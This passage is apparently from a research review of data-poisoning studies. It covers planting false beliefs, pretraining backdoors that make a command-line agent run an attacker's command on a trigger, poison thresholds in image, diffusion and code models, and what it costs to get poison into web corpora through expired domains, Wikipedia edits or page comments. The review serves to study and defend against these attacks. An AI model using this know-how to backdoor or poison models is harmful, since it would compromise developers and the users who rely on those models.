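A false belief has to displace something the model already knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied implanting false beliefs as a possible safety tool that would let developers control what a model believes. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. They then fine-tuned a finished assistant, usually the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, on these documents.

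The experiments used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per false claim. Models typically began to believe a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, they answered direct questions as if the more plausible falsehoods were true, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Belief in blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, kept increasing with more documents. Across 24 false claims, the probability the model gave to the false answer before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests.

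For plausible claims, the number of exposures mattered more than the number of different documents. Repeating a much smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps did not weaken the model's belief. For one blatant falsehood, however, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models believed them at least as strongly as smaller ones. Every model got the same kind of training, though, so this doesn't show how few documents each size needs. Half of the training documents were about the false claim, a far higher share than an outsider could reach in pretraining. Later work has used similar amounts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents for each claim it plants by this method.

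In pretraining, a false claim would also compete with true statements in the same corpus. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts that gave either the right answer to a factual question or a plausible wrong one. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27–33% of the time when half were false, and over 55% of the time when at least 90% were false.

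About 30% of the answers matched neither version. Of the rest, about 10% were false when 10% of the texts were false, and about 43% were false when half the texts were. The models came close to reproducing the mixture they had trained on, as the share hypothesis predicts when clean text covers the same subject as the poison.

Every run had the same length, so a higher share of false texts also meant more of them. But the number alone doesn't seem to explain the result. When all the texts were false, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. A full run of 12,000 steps with 10% false texts had little effect, even though it contained as many false texts as 1,200 steps with only false texts.

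Vaccine misinformation also contradicts a lot of clean text, but a small amount had a measurable effect in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues. According to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, the researchers inserted AI-written falsehoods into the Pile, a popular training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, a news report on the study, states that 2,000 articles, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, raised harmful content by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that performance on standard language benchmarks did not change. A 4.8% rise falls far short of making a model reliably hold a false belief, so 2,000 articles is not a poison threshold. The result also comes from a single corpus size, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned articles or their share of the training data.

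### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues were the first to show that poisoning pretraining data can make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that uses a computer's command line. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks, followed by preference training on about 9,400 pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

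One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. The other was a rare string of symbols placed in text that the agent reads. The researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and sampled 32 responses to each. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Company path: at least once in 32 tries | Company path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
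|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The single-try columns count individual responses that contain the command. The 32-try columns count prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contains it, so a weak backdoor can look fairly strong in those columns.

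Success was also uneven across prompts. In one rare-string run, 4.0% of responses contained the command. Only 20% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 tries, and it appeared in roughly one in five responses to those prompts. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, about 73% would have produced it at least once.

In the largest model, the company path worked about nine times as often as the rare string, even though both triggers had the same payload and the same amount of poison. Part of the gap may come from the test prompts. The company path appeared in requests to set something up, where running an installation script is a natural response. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as checking files, so the payload had to replace the command the user wanted.

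New paths worked as well as those in the poison, so the path trigger didn't depend on memorised paths. But Hu and colleagues report no test of setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much the models responded to the name and how much to the type of request.

Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly weakened the path backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter models, it succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, so the result is weak evidence of whether the backdoor would survive a commercial developer's much longer training.

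### Why stating the rule beat demonstrating it

All of these results come from poisoned documents that state the rule in ordinary technical prose, mentioning as if it were normal practice that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues had. These are imitation chats in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

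Demonstrations worked far less well than stated rules. In the 4-billion-parameter agents, demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% of company-path prompts and stated rules on 92.7%. On rare-string prompts, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%, respectively.

The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying in chats, which clean post-training can easily overwrite because it consists of many chats with different replies. A stated rule is more like a fact. Post-training teaches the model to use a command line but doesn't contradict the rule, so the agent can still act on it, even in a chat format that the poison never contained.

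Slocum and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. They planted false claims as effectively with made-up conversations as with documents, provided the model trained on both sides of the conversation. The assistant stated the claim openly in those conversations, so a chat format does not prevent a model from learning a stated fact.

But the two kinds of poison also differed in number and variety. The stated rules combined 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles, and the demonstrations combined 10,000 topics with 20 styles. If the researchers used each combination once, they had 500,000 statements and 200,000 longer demonstrations, with the same number of tokens in each set.

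Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents barely changed a model's answers to direct questions but made the model much more likely to apply the false claim in other contexts. A 2.5-fold difference in number probably can't account for a gap as large as 3.2% to 92.7%, but equal numbers would have made the comparison cleaner.

### From percentages to documents

Hu and colleagues describe most of their poison as a share of tokens. For a run with 0.0005% poison they also give the number of documents, 2,500, which makes it possible to convert the main result:

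$$2{,}500 \times \frac{0.1\%}{0.0005\%} = 500{,}000$$

The 92.7% success rate therefore required about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. That is 2,000 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed, but only about 240 times as many tokens, because the gibberish documents were longer.

In a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string produced the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 responses. A backdoor that works about once in 1,400 tries is far from reliable. With 50,000 documents, the string worked on only 0.8% of prompts, a drop that the researchers attribute to noise. The poison probably did have an effect, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command.

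The company-path backdoor might need far fewer than 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter agents never produced the command, although they had trained on smaller corpora. The researchers report no company-path runs between 2,500 and 500,000 documents, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that 200-fold range.

Since all the 0.1% runs used the same 100 billion tokens, they don't show whether 500,000 documents would work as well in a larger corpus.

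### Opposite trends with model size

The larger agents were more vulnerable after post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of a planted brand preference. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger, but the studies also differ in measures, model sizes, poison and post-training.

The single-try rate rises even more steeply, from 0.7% to 50.9%, so the upward trend doesn't come from allowing 32 tries. But both rates count only responses with the complete command, including the attacker's address. A small model might link the trigger to the payload and still get the address wrong, so part of the trend could reflect how well models can reproduce the address. Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers, which doesn't require the model to reproduce anything exactly.

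The studies conflict less over the range of model sizes they share. Graf and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the decline occurred below 709 million. In the agent study, every 4-billion-parameter run with the path trigger beat every run of the smaller models, but the results for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models overlap each other.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement, because Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more despite training on more poison, and Hu and colleagues gave every model the same poison. Hu and colleagues' smallest model trained on far more clean text for its size (167 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest), which could have made it forget more. But it trained on a poisoned document about every 200,000 tokens, so it had little time to forget between exposures.

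The studies also differ in how often they repeat the same poison. Hu and colleagues used far more varied documents than Graf and colleagues, who used only 40 short texts per pair of companies. At 0.1% poison, Graf and colleagues' largest model therefore trained on each text roughly 26,000 times. Such repetitive poison might plant a shallower preference, but repetition doesn't explain why larger models lost more of that preference. At 0.001% poison, the 709-million-parameter model trained on each text only about 140 times and kept 14% of the effect, while the smallest model kept 40% after about 1,300 repetitions at 0.1%.

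More importantly, only Graf and colleagues have a good measurement from before post-training. Hu and colleagues tested their pretrained models in a chat format those models had never seen. Of the three 4-billion-parameter runs with the company path, one already succeeded on 85% of prompts and the other two on less than 5%, so the test is a poor measure of how well each model had learned the rule.

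Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining the association through post-training, but these models may instead have learned it better beforehand. A larger model can learn more of the association and still lose more of it during post-training, as Graf and colleagues' largest model did at 0.001% poison.

Fine-tuning also had a different role in each study. Nearly half of Hu and colleagues' examples taught the model to answer with commands, where the payload could naturally appear. Graf and colleagues used chat and safety data, which would not encourage a biased comparison of two companies. Researchers could test whether larger agents retain more by measuring the probability of the malicious command in plain text before and after fine-tuning, at every model size.

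### Behaviour adapted to each situation

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties, distinguishes a simple backdoor from a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model works out for itself how to advance the attacker's interests and avoid detection. The report says it is unclear whether poisoning pretraining data could plant such a loyalty, because the attacker has so little control over what the model learns. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether poisoning could plant commands that depend on the state of the machine, or security flaws tailored to the code an agent is editing. Research on attacks against code-suggestion models has explored the danger of such flaws.

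Planting false beliefs may offer a partial route to such behaviour. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested whether it would use the wrong temperature in tasks such as writing software for an oven. In tests like this, models usually acted on the planted claims, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A single claim can therefore shape many responses that the attacker never wrote. But these models were trained on 40,000 documents about one isolated fact, and the researchers did not try to plant values or goals.

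### Does the threshold rise with complexity?

The table compares the amounts of poison in these experiments. It gives token counts where the average document length is known.

| Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned documents or examples | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 | 0.42 million | Learned at all four model sizes |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50–90 | – | Over 80% success |
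| Response to input length (*MetaBackdoor*) | Fine-tuning | 90 | – | 91% success |
| Hidden upload after a date (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | – | 90% success becomes common |
| False fact (Slocum and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 2,000–10,000 | 1–5 million | Belief appears |
| Vaccine misinformation (Futurism) | Pretraining | 2,000 | 1 million | 4.8% more harmful content |
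| Command after a company path (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% in 32 tries, after post-training |

Gibberish and language switches are at the low end of the range of poison amounts and the agent's command is at the high end, which might suggest that complex behaviours need more poison. Some researchers plan their experiments on that basis. *Train Once, Answer All* used ten times as much poison for a backdoor that repeats the preceding text as for gibberish, following the poison shares that Zhang and colleagues had tested.

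But the rows differ in more than complexity. Almost every row uses a different definition of success, only the agent backdoor had to survive a full course of post-training, and 500,000 documents is just the number Hu and colleagues chose to use. The comparison also depends on whether the poison is measured in documents or in amount of text. Planting a false fact takes at least eight times as many documents as causing gibberish, but at the low end only about 2.4 times as much text.

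Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest that a behaviour's complexity matters less than how much it conflicts with what the model has learned or what the user has asked for. An inverse cube law of gravity is no more complicated than self-repairing concrete, but it contradicts more of what the model has learned, and teaching it to the model took more documents. Hu and colleagues used the same malicious command with both of their triggers, and the model produced it far less often when the user had asked for something unrelated.

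## Image-text models, image generators and code models

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models trained on ordinary text. Researchers have also poisoned models that match images with captions, generate images or write code. The earliest test of a constant poison count on these models came four years before that of Souly and colleagues. Only three of the studies below kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data. Most of the others show that a low share of poison worked in a dataset of one size, which is not evidence that the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

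### Image-text models

An image-text model such as OpenAI's CLIP has one network for images and another for captions. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a photo, a user compares its list with the lists for captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar caption. A poisoned example is an image with a misleading caption.

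Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tried two attacks. The first made the model misclassify one particular image by pairing it with captions for the wrong class. Three such pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million, the same share (0.0001%), succeeded 20% of the time. The success rate should have risen if only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, and stayed the same if only their share mattered. But the two datasets also differ in content, and each rate comes from just 32 trained models, so the comparison supports neither hypothesis.

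The second attack was a backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard patch. The researchers added the patch to many different images and paired them with captions for the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.01%), the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Training made 30 passes through the data, so the model processed poisoned pairs 9,000 times in total.

Carlini and Terzis then varied the amount of clean data from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. Measuring success rates precisely would have taken too much computing, so they measured the similarity between the model's representations of two images that both had the patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong at every dataset size, although the poison fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong in datasets of up to 1 million pairs (0.0075%) but weakened at 2 million (0.0038%) and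 3 million (0.0025%). They infer that once there are enough poisoned samples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

However, a fixed share would explain these results too. If the backdoor needed about 0.005% of the data, 300 poisoned pairs would be enough for any dataset up to 6 million pairs, and 75 would be enough only up to 1.5 million. To separate the two hypotheses, the researchers would have had to test very few poisoned pairs in a small dataset. At 0.005%, two or three should be enough to backdoor a model trained on 50,000 pairs.

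*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) comes closer to this test. Its backdoors put the trigger in the caption, so that a search containing a certain word or sentence returns pictures of boats. The researchers kept the poison fraction fixed and varied the size of the dataset. Success rose quickly with dataset size and then levelled off. If only the fraction mattered, success should have stayed flat, so the result supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters. However, smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, and a model with less training is worse at finding any picture.

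In the main experiments, which used a million pairs from one dataset, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs (0.005–0.0075%) were enough to put a boat in the top five results more than 80% of the time. With a million pairs from a noisier dataset, the attack needed about 75 poisoned pairs (0.0075%) with the trigger word and about 250 (0.025%) with the trigger sentence. The threshold can vary more than threefold between datasets of the same size.

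The placement of the poison patch also matters. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 75 of 3 million pairs (0.0025%), the model learned the backdoor if the patch was always in the same corner, but not if its position varied. With more than 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), varying the position worked better.

Later studies mostly test defences, so their authors need a backdoor that works reliably, not the smallest one possible:

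| Study | Poisoned pairs | Dataset | Poison fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CleanCLIP* (2023) | 1,500 | about 3 million | 0.05% |
| *Perturb and Recover* (2024) | 2,000 | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) | 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% |

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough to backdoor CLIP, while attacks on ordinary image classifiers generally poison 1–10%. They also found an unintentional backdoor in a public dataset of about 3 million image-text pairs, and a popular open model had learned it. However, the largest dataset in these poisoning experiments had 15 million pairs, while OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million.

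### Image generators and the images of one concept

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the model gets a caption and its image with random noise added, and learns to remove the noise. It can then start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a new caption. A poisoned example pairs a caption about one subject with a picture of another, such as "a dog running in snow" with a picture of a cat.

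In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that the amount of poison should be compared with the amount of clean data related to the targeted concept, not with the whole dataset. An attacker who wants to spoil a model's pictures of dogs has to outweigh only the clean training pictures of dogs and similar animals. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, only 0.1% of captions contain the word "dog". More than 92% of the concepts they counted each appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions.

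The Nightshade paper trained a model from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 related to each concept it attacked. A simple attack, which paired captions with mismatched pictures, needed hundreds of poisoned images. The optimised version, Nightshade, needed far fewer. It uses captions that focus on the target concept and slightly alters real pictures of it, so that the model processes them almost as if they showed a different subject. Because these pictures all push the model in the same direction, each one has more influence than a typical clean picture.

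| Attack | Poisoned images | Share of the million images | Relative to the concept's 2,260 clean images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pictures | 500 | 0.05% | 22% | 77% |
| Mismatched pictures | 1,000 | 0.1% | 44% | 92% |
| Nightshade | 50 | 0.005% | 2% | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | 200 | 0.02% | 9% | over 84% |

The success rate is the share of generated pictures that an image classifier assigned to another concept, so a picture of the wrong animal counts even if it isn't the animal the attacker chose.

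Shan and colleagues then added more clean images related to the target concept. The number of Nightshade images needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of related clean images, averaging 2% of that number. This matches the share hypothesis, applied to one concept instead of the whole dataset.

A sparse concept makes the required fraction of poisoned images very small, but the required number can still grow with the dataset. If a developer expands the million-image dataset tenfold with the same mix of subjects, the average concept has 22,600 related images instead of 2,260. Poisoning 2% of them then takes about 450 images instead of 45, which is 0.0045% of the dataset in both cases. The number would stay constant only if none of the new images were related to the concept.

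The next table applies the 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic, using the shares of related images that Shan and colleagues measured.

| Concept | Related images among 600 million | 2% of these | Share of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 10.1 million | 203,000 | 0.034% |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 | 0.002% |
| Fantasy | 282,000 | 5,600 | 0.0009% |
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,400 | 0.0002% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 2% figure comes from a model trained on a much smaller dataset. Still, the number of images needed depends heavily on the concept. Spoiling "night" would take about 140 times as many as spoiling "alien" in the same dataset.

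### Poisoning an update to a finished generator

Nightshade is best known for using fewer than 100 poisoned images to corrupt the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. Developers had trained the model on more than 600 million images, but the researchers added the poison later, when they continued the finished model's training on 100,000 new images. The result is consistent with the table because 100 poisoned images were 0.1% of the data in that update.

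They estimate that the generators had already trained on an average of 986,000 images per concept before the update. If the new data had roughly the same mix of concepts, the update contained only about 160 clean images related to each one, so 100 poisoned images made up nearly 40% of the update's images related to that concept. The earlier images offered little protection, perhaps because the generators had trained on them before the poisoned ones. An attacker may therefore need far fewer images to poison an update than to poison the original training.

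After poisoning Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images, the researchers trained it on another 200,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Damaging the whole model took much more poison. Image quality fell sharply for unrelated prompts when Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 poisoned images each. The total of 25,000 was a quarter of the number of clean images in their standard update. Code models also take a lot of poison to damage broadly. *Train in Vain* (2026) tested poison meant to make a code dataset useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 23% of programming problems, down from 29%.

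### Backdoors in diffusion models

An ordinary word such as "dog" triggers Nightshade. Recent studies have also planted backdoors with artificial triggers in diffusion models, but they provide little evidence about how many poisoned images an attacker needs. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) attacked ControlNet, an add-on that steers Stable Diffusion with an extra input such as a sketch. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a visual mark in that input made the model produce explicit images. The backdoor almost disappeared when the user set the add-on's weight below 0.4.

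*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) used small image datasets. In one test on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny images, the attack succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 12% for clean data. Neither result comes from a test of the same number of poisoned images across datasets of different sizes.

### Code models

A code-suggestion model is a language model trained mostly on public source code. A poisoned example is usually a file in which an insecure command replaces the secure one that programmers normally use in a given situation. That situation can then be the trigger, so the attack works without any contact between the attacker and the programmer.

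Schuster and colleagues introduced this attack in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). They added 800 poisoned files for each insecure suggestion to a corpus from 2,800 code repositories. A GPT-2 model trained on this corpus always gave a weak encryption setting as its first suggestion, which it had never done before the attack. Some attacks that targeted a single software project used 6,000 files, half of which contained secure code to avoid affecting other projects. The experiments used only one corpus, so they don't show how the number of files needed changes with corpus size.

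Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, did vary the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model to suggest four kinds of insecure code, using the same 160 poisoned files each time. They also developed two attacks that are harder to spot: one hides the poison in comments, and the other also leaves out part of the insecure command, which the model must fill in from the surrounding code. The table shows how often at least one of ten suggestions was insecure, averaged over the four kinds of code and up to three passes through the data.

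| Attack | 160 of 80,000 files (0.2%) | 160 of 160,000 files (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in plain sight | 41.9% | 36.3% |
| Insecure code in comments | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Part of the command missing | 20.4% | 20.0% |

Doubling the clean data lowered the first two rates by about six points and barely changed the third. If the attack needed a fixed share of poisoned data, the rates should have dropped more. For one kind of insecure code, the researchers also tried 240,000 files (0.067% poisoned) and saw no significant difference from 80,000.

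Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of dataset sizes, using models that write descriptions of code. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, and the payload was a fixed false description. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 and increased the dataset from 100,000 examples (0.02% poisoned) to 300,000 (0.007%). When the trigger was identical in every poisoned example, the attack's success rate stayed above 70% in one model and above 60% in another. A third model did not learn the backdoor at any of these sizes.

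The attack mostly failed on the full dataset of 454,451 examples, of which 0.004% were poisoned. The identical trigger worked 2–3% of the time, and the best result for any trigger was 14%. Wang and colleagues still count this as a successful backdoor, and it may be one for an attacker who can try many times. However, this is also the clearest case in code models of a fixed number of poisoned examples becoming unreliable as clean data increased.

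A fixed share of poisoned data doesn't explain the results either. Poisoning 0.01% of the data failed with 10,000 examples (1 poisoned) but worked with 200,000 (20 poisoned).

Their results fit a threshold that grows more slowly than the dataset. With 10,000 examples, most attacks went from almost no success with three poisoned examples to over 80% with nine. With 454,451, even 20 were too few. The threshold more than doubled while the dataset grew 45-fold, which implies a dilution exponent of at least 0.2. That is higher than the maximum of 0.13 implied by the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, perhaps because these models are much smaller. The exact value is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. In one model, one trigger succeeded only 10% of the time at 250,000 examples but usually more than 50% at other dataset sizes up to 300,000.

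Other recent studies of code models don't test this directly. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) produced 84 poisoned models of about 7 billion parameters, with 1–5% of the data poisoned. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) used 20 poisoned examples for most of its attacks and 140 for the attack with part of the command missing. Both studies are about detecting or tracing attacks rather than finding the smallest number of poisoned examples an attack needs.

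### Larger models are not always easier to poison

Carlini and Terzis found that larger image-text models were easier to backdoor than smaller ones trained on the same data. Their attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked on models with 5 million, and always worked on models with about 30 million. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar evidence that more complex diffusion models are easier to poison.

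Code models don't show the same trend. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000 (0.2%), all three attacks by Aghakhani and colleagues were slightly less successful on a 2.7-billion-parameter model than on a 350-million-parameter one. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, also found that using a larger model didn't consistently help the attacker. One possible reason for the difference is that the smallest image-text models lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor, while even the smaller code models had enough.

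### Does the amount of relevant clean data explain the differences?

The argument of Shan and colleagues can be extended to other models by counting the clean examples that contradict the poison. For Nightshade, these are correct pictures of the concept. For a code model, they are files that use the secure command in the same situation. For an artificial trigger, there are usually none. A simple formula for the poison threshold is then

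$$k^{*} \approx k_0 + r\,n_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of contradicting clean examples, $r$ is the number of poisoned examples needed to offset each of them, and $k_0$ is the number of poisoned examples needed when no clean examples contradict them. As with triggers that occur naturally in text, the threshold grows with the dataset only if $n_c$ does.

This explains the biggest contrast between these models. Nightshade attacks a common word, and its threshold rises linearly with the number of related clean images, with $r$ about 0.02. The checkerboard patch and the line of code that never runs don't appear in clean data, and their thresholds grow much more slowly than the dataset. It also helps explain how three poisoned pairs among 3 million could change the classification of a single image, since no clean pair contained that image.

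Wang and colleagues provide some further support. They tried 96 different words in their trigger, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the clean examples. With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000 (0.1%), rarer words tended to work better, although the correlation was weak (−0.11 to −0.40). Symbols that never appeared in the clean data had above-average success in 17 of 18 runs.

The formula fits the results of Aghakhani and colleagues less well. Judging by how common the relevant files were in their data, a training set of 80,000 files would contain about 440 clean ones that contradict the poison for cross-site scripting, a common web vulnerability. It would contain about 280 for unsafe data loading and only about 30 for unsafe file access. Cross-site scripting was the hardest to plant, as the formula predicts, but unsafe data loading was among the easiest. The researchers suggest another reason for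 the differences: how common each insecure command already was. The command for cross-site scripting appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 87 times for unsafe data loading and 504 for unsafe file access.

These estimates also make the test with 240,000 files less convincing. It used unsafe file access, for which even a dataset of that size would have only about 90 contradicting files, fewer than the 160 poisoned ones. Cross-site scripting would have been a harder test, with about 1,300 contradicting files at that size.

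However, contradicting examples can't be the only source of dilution. The clean data contained neither the checkerboard patch nor the line of code that never runs, yet 75 poisoned pairs lost some of their effect when the training set exceeded a million pairs, and 20 poisoned code examples mostly stopped working when it exceeded 300,000 examples. Unrelated clean data seems to have weakened both backdoors. Carlini and Terzis saw no such decline with 300 poisoned pairs, possibly because 300 was far enough above the threshold to hide it.

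## What it costs to get a fixed number of documents into a corpus

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poisoned examples straight into the training data. Someone who publishes text on the web can't do that, because crawlers miss many pages and developers discard most of what the crawlers collect. If $k^{*}$ poisoned documents have to reach the corpus and each attempt has an inclusion probability of $p$, the attacker needs about

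$$\text{attempts} = \frac{k^{*}}{p}$$

A constant poison threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a constant cost. The cost also depends on $p$, which developers and website owners can change.

### From web page to training corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links and stores the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages each month. Some sites refuse crawlers altogether. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) that by July 2025 more than a million customers of the web company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers.

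Common Crawl stores a page's code without running its scripts, so it misses any text they load. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of propaganda in the archive, checked pages from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, and found only empty shells.

Developers then extract the main text from each page and drop menus and other clutter. They keep pages in the languages they want, use rules to remove very short, repetitive or symbol-heavy pages, and often score quality with a trained classifier. They also remove near-duplicates, which makes it less effective for an attacker to post the same text many times. Some developers have a language model rewrite the remaining pages in cleaner prose.

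Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through their reproductions of the filters behind three public datasets. C4's filters kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's 8.7% and DCLM's 0.2%. The DCLM figure is very rough because it amounts to about four pages. Part of the loss occurred because only 28.1% of the pages were in English.

### The first cost estimates

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues published the first estimates of what it costs to get poisoned data into a dataset. They studied ten image datasets that maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the images. Some of the listed domains had expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it.

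For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. At these prices an image costs a fraction of a cent, so a few hundred would cost no more than one suitable domain.

To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-text model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time, even though this kind of attacker can't change the captions. The researchers also bought a few expired domains, logged the requests for six months, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

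Their second estimate concerns Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. A bad edit made just before an article is copied remains in the published copy even if volunteers soon revert it. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could get edits into the published copies of 6.5% of English articles. They ignored account bans and limits on editing speed, which would lower the figure.

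Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check it. But three datasets published later had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

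The $60 figure doesn't apply to a language model trained on Common Crawl, because the archive stores the pages themselves. Buying a domain after the crawl doesn't alter the stored copy. The attacker would have to control the page before the crawler's next visit, and the text would still have to pass the filters.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for a different route, comments on ordinary web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with their own text, without posting anything on live sites. They then processed the edited pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, a recent public corpus.

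| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page shows comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The first row comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. The last three steps together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, which gives an inclusion probability of about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, without an explanation for the difference. Both figures are higher than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents.

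If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes attempts on roughly 190,000 pages; at 0.15%, it takes about 167,000. Most attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need to place only about 6,500 comments. The next table applies the same formula to larger amounts of poison from earlier experiments.

| Planted behaviour | Documents in the corpus | Pages to try | Pages with comments among them |
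|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in a pretrained model | 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| Gibberish that survives post-training (rough estimate) | 3,300 | 2.5 million | 86,000 |
| An agent's command after a company path (amount used, not a threshold) | 500,000 | 380 million | 13 million |

For the last row, an attacker would have to try about a fifth of the pages in a monthly Common Crawl release. Automated posting might be enough for the first row, as Graf and colleagues argue, but the agent attack looks infeasible this way unless its true threshold is far below 500,000.

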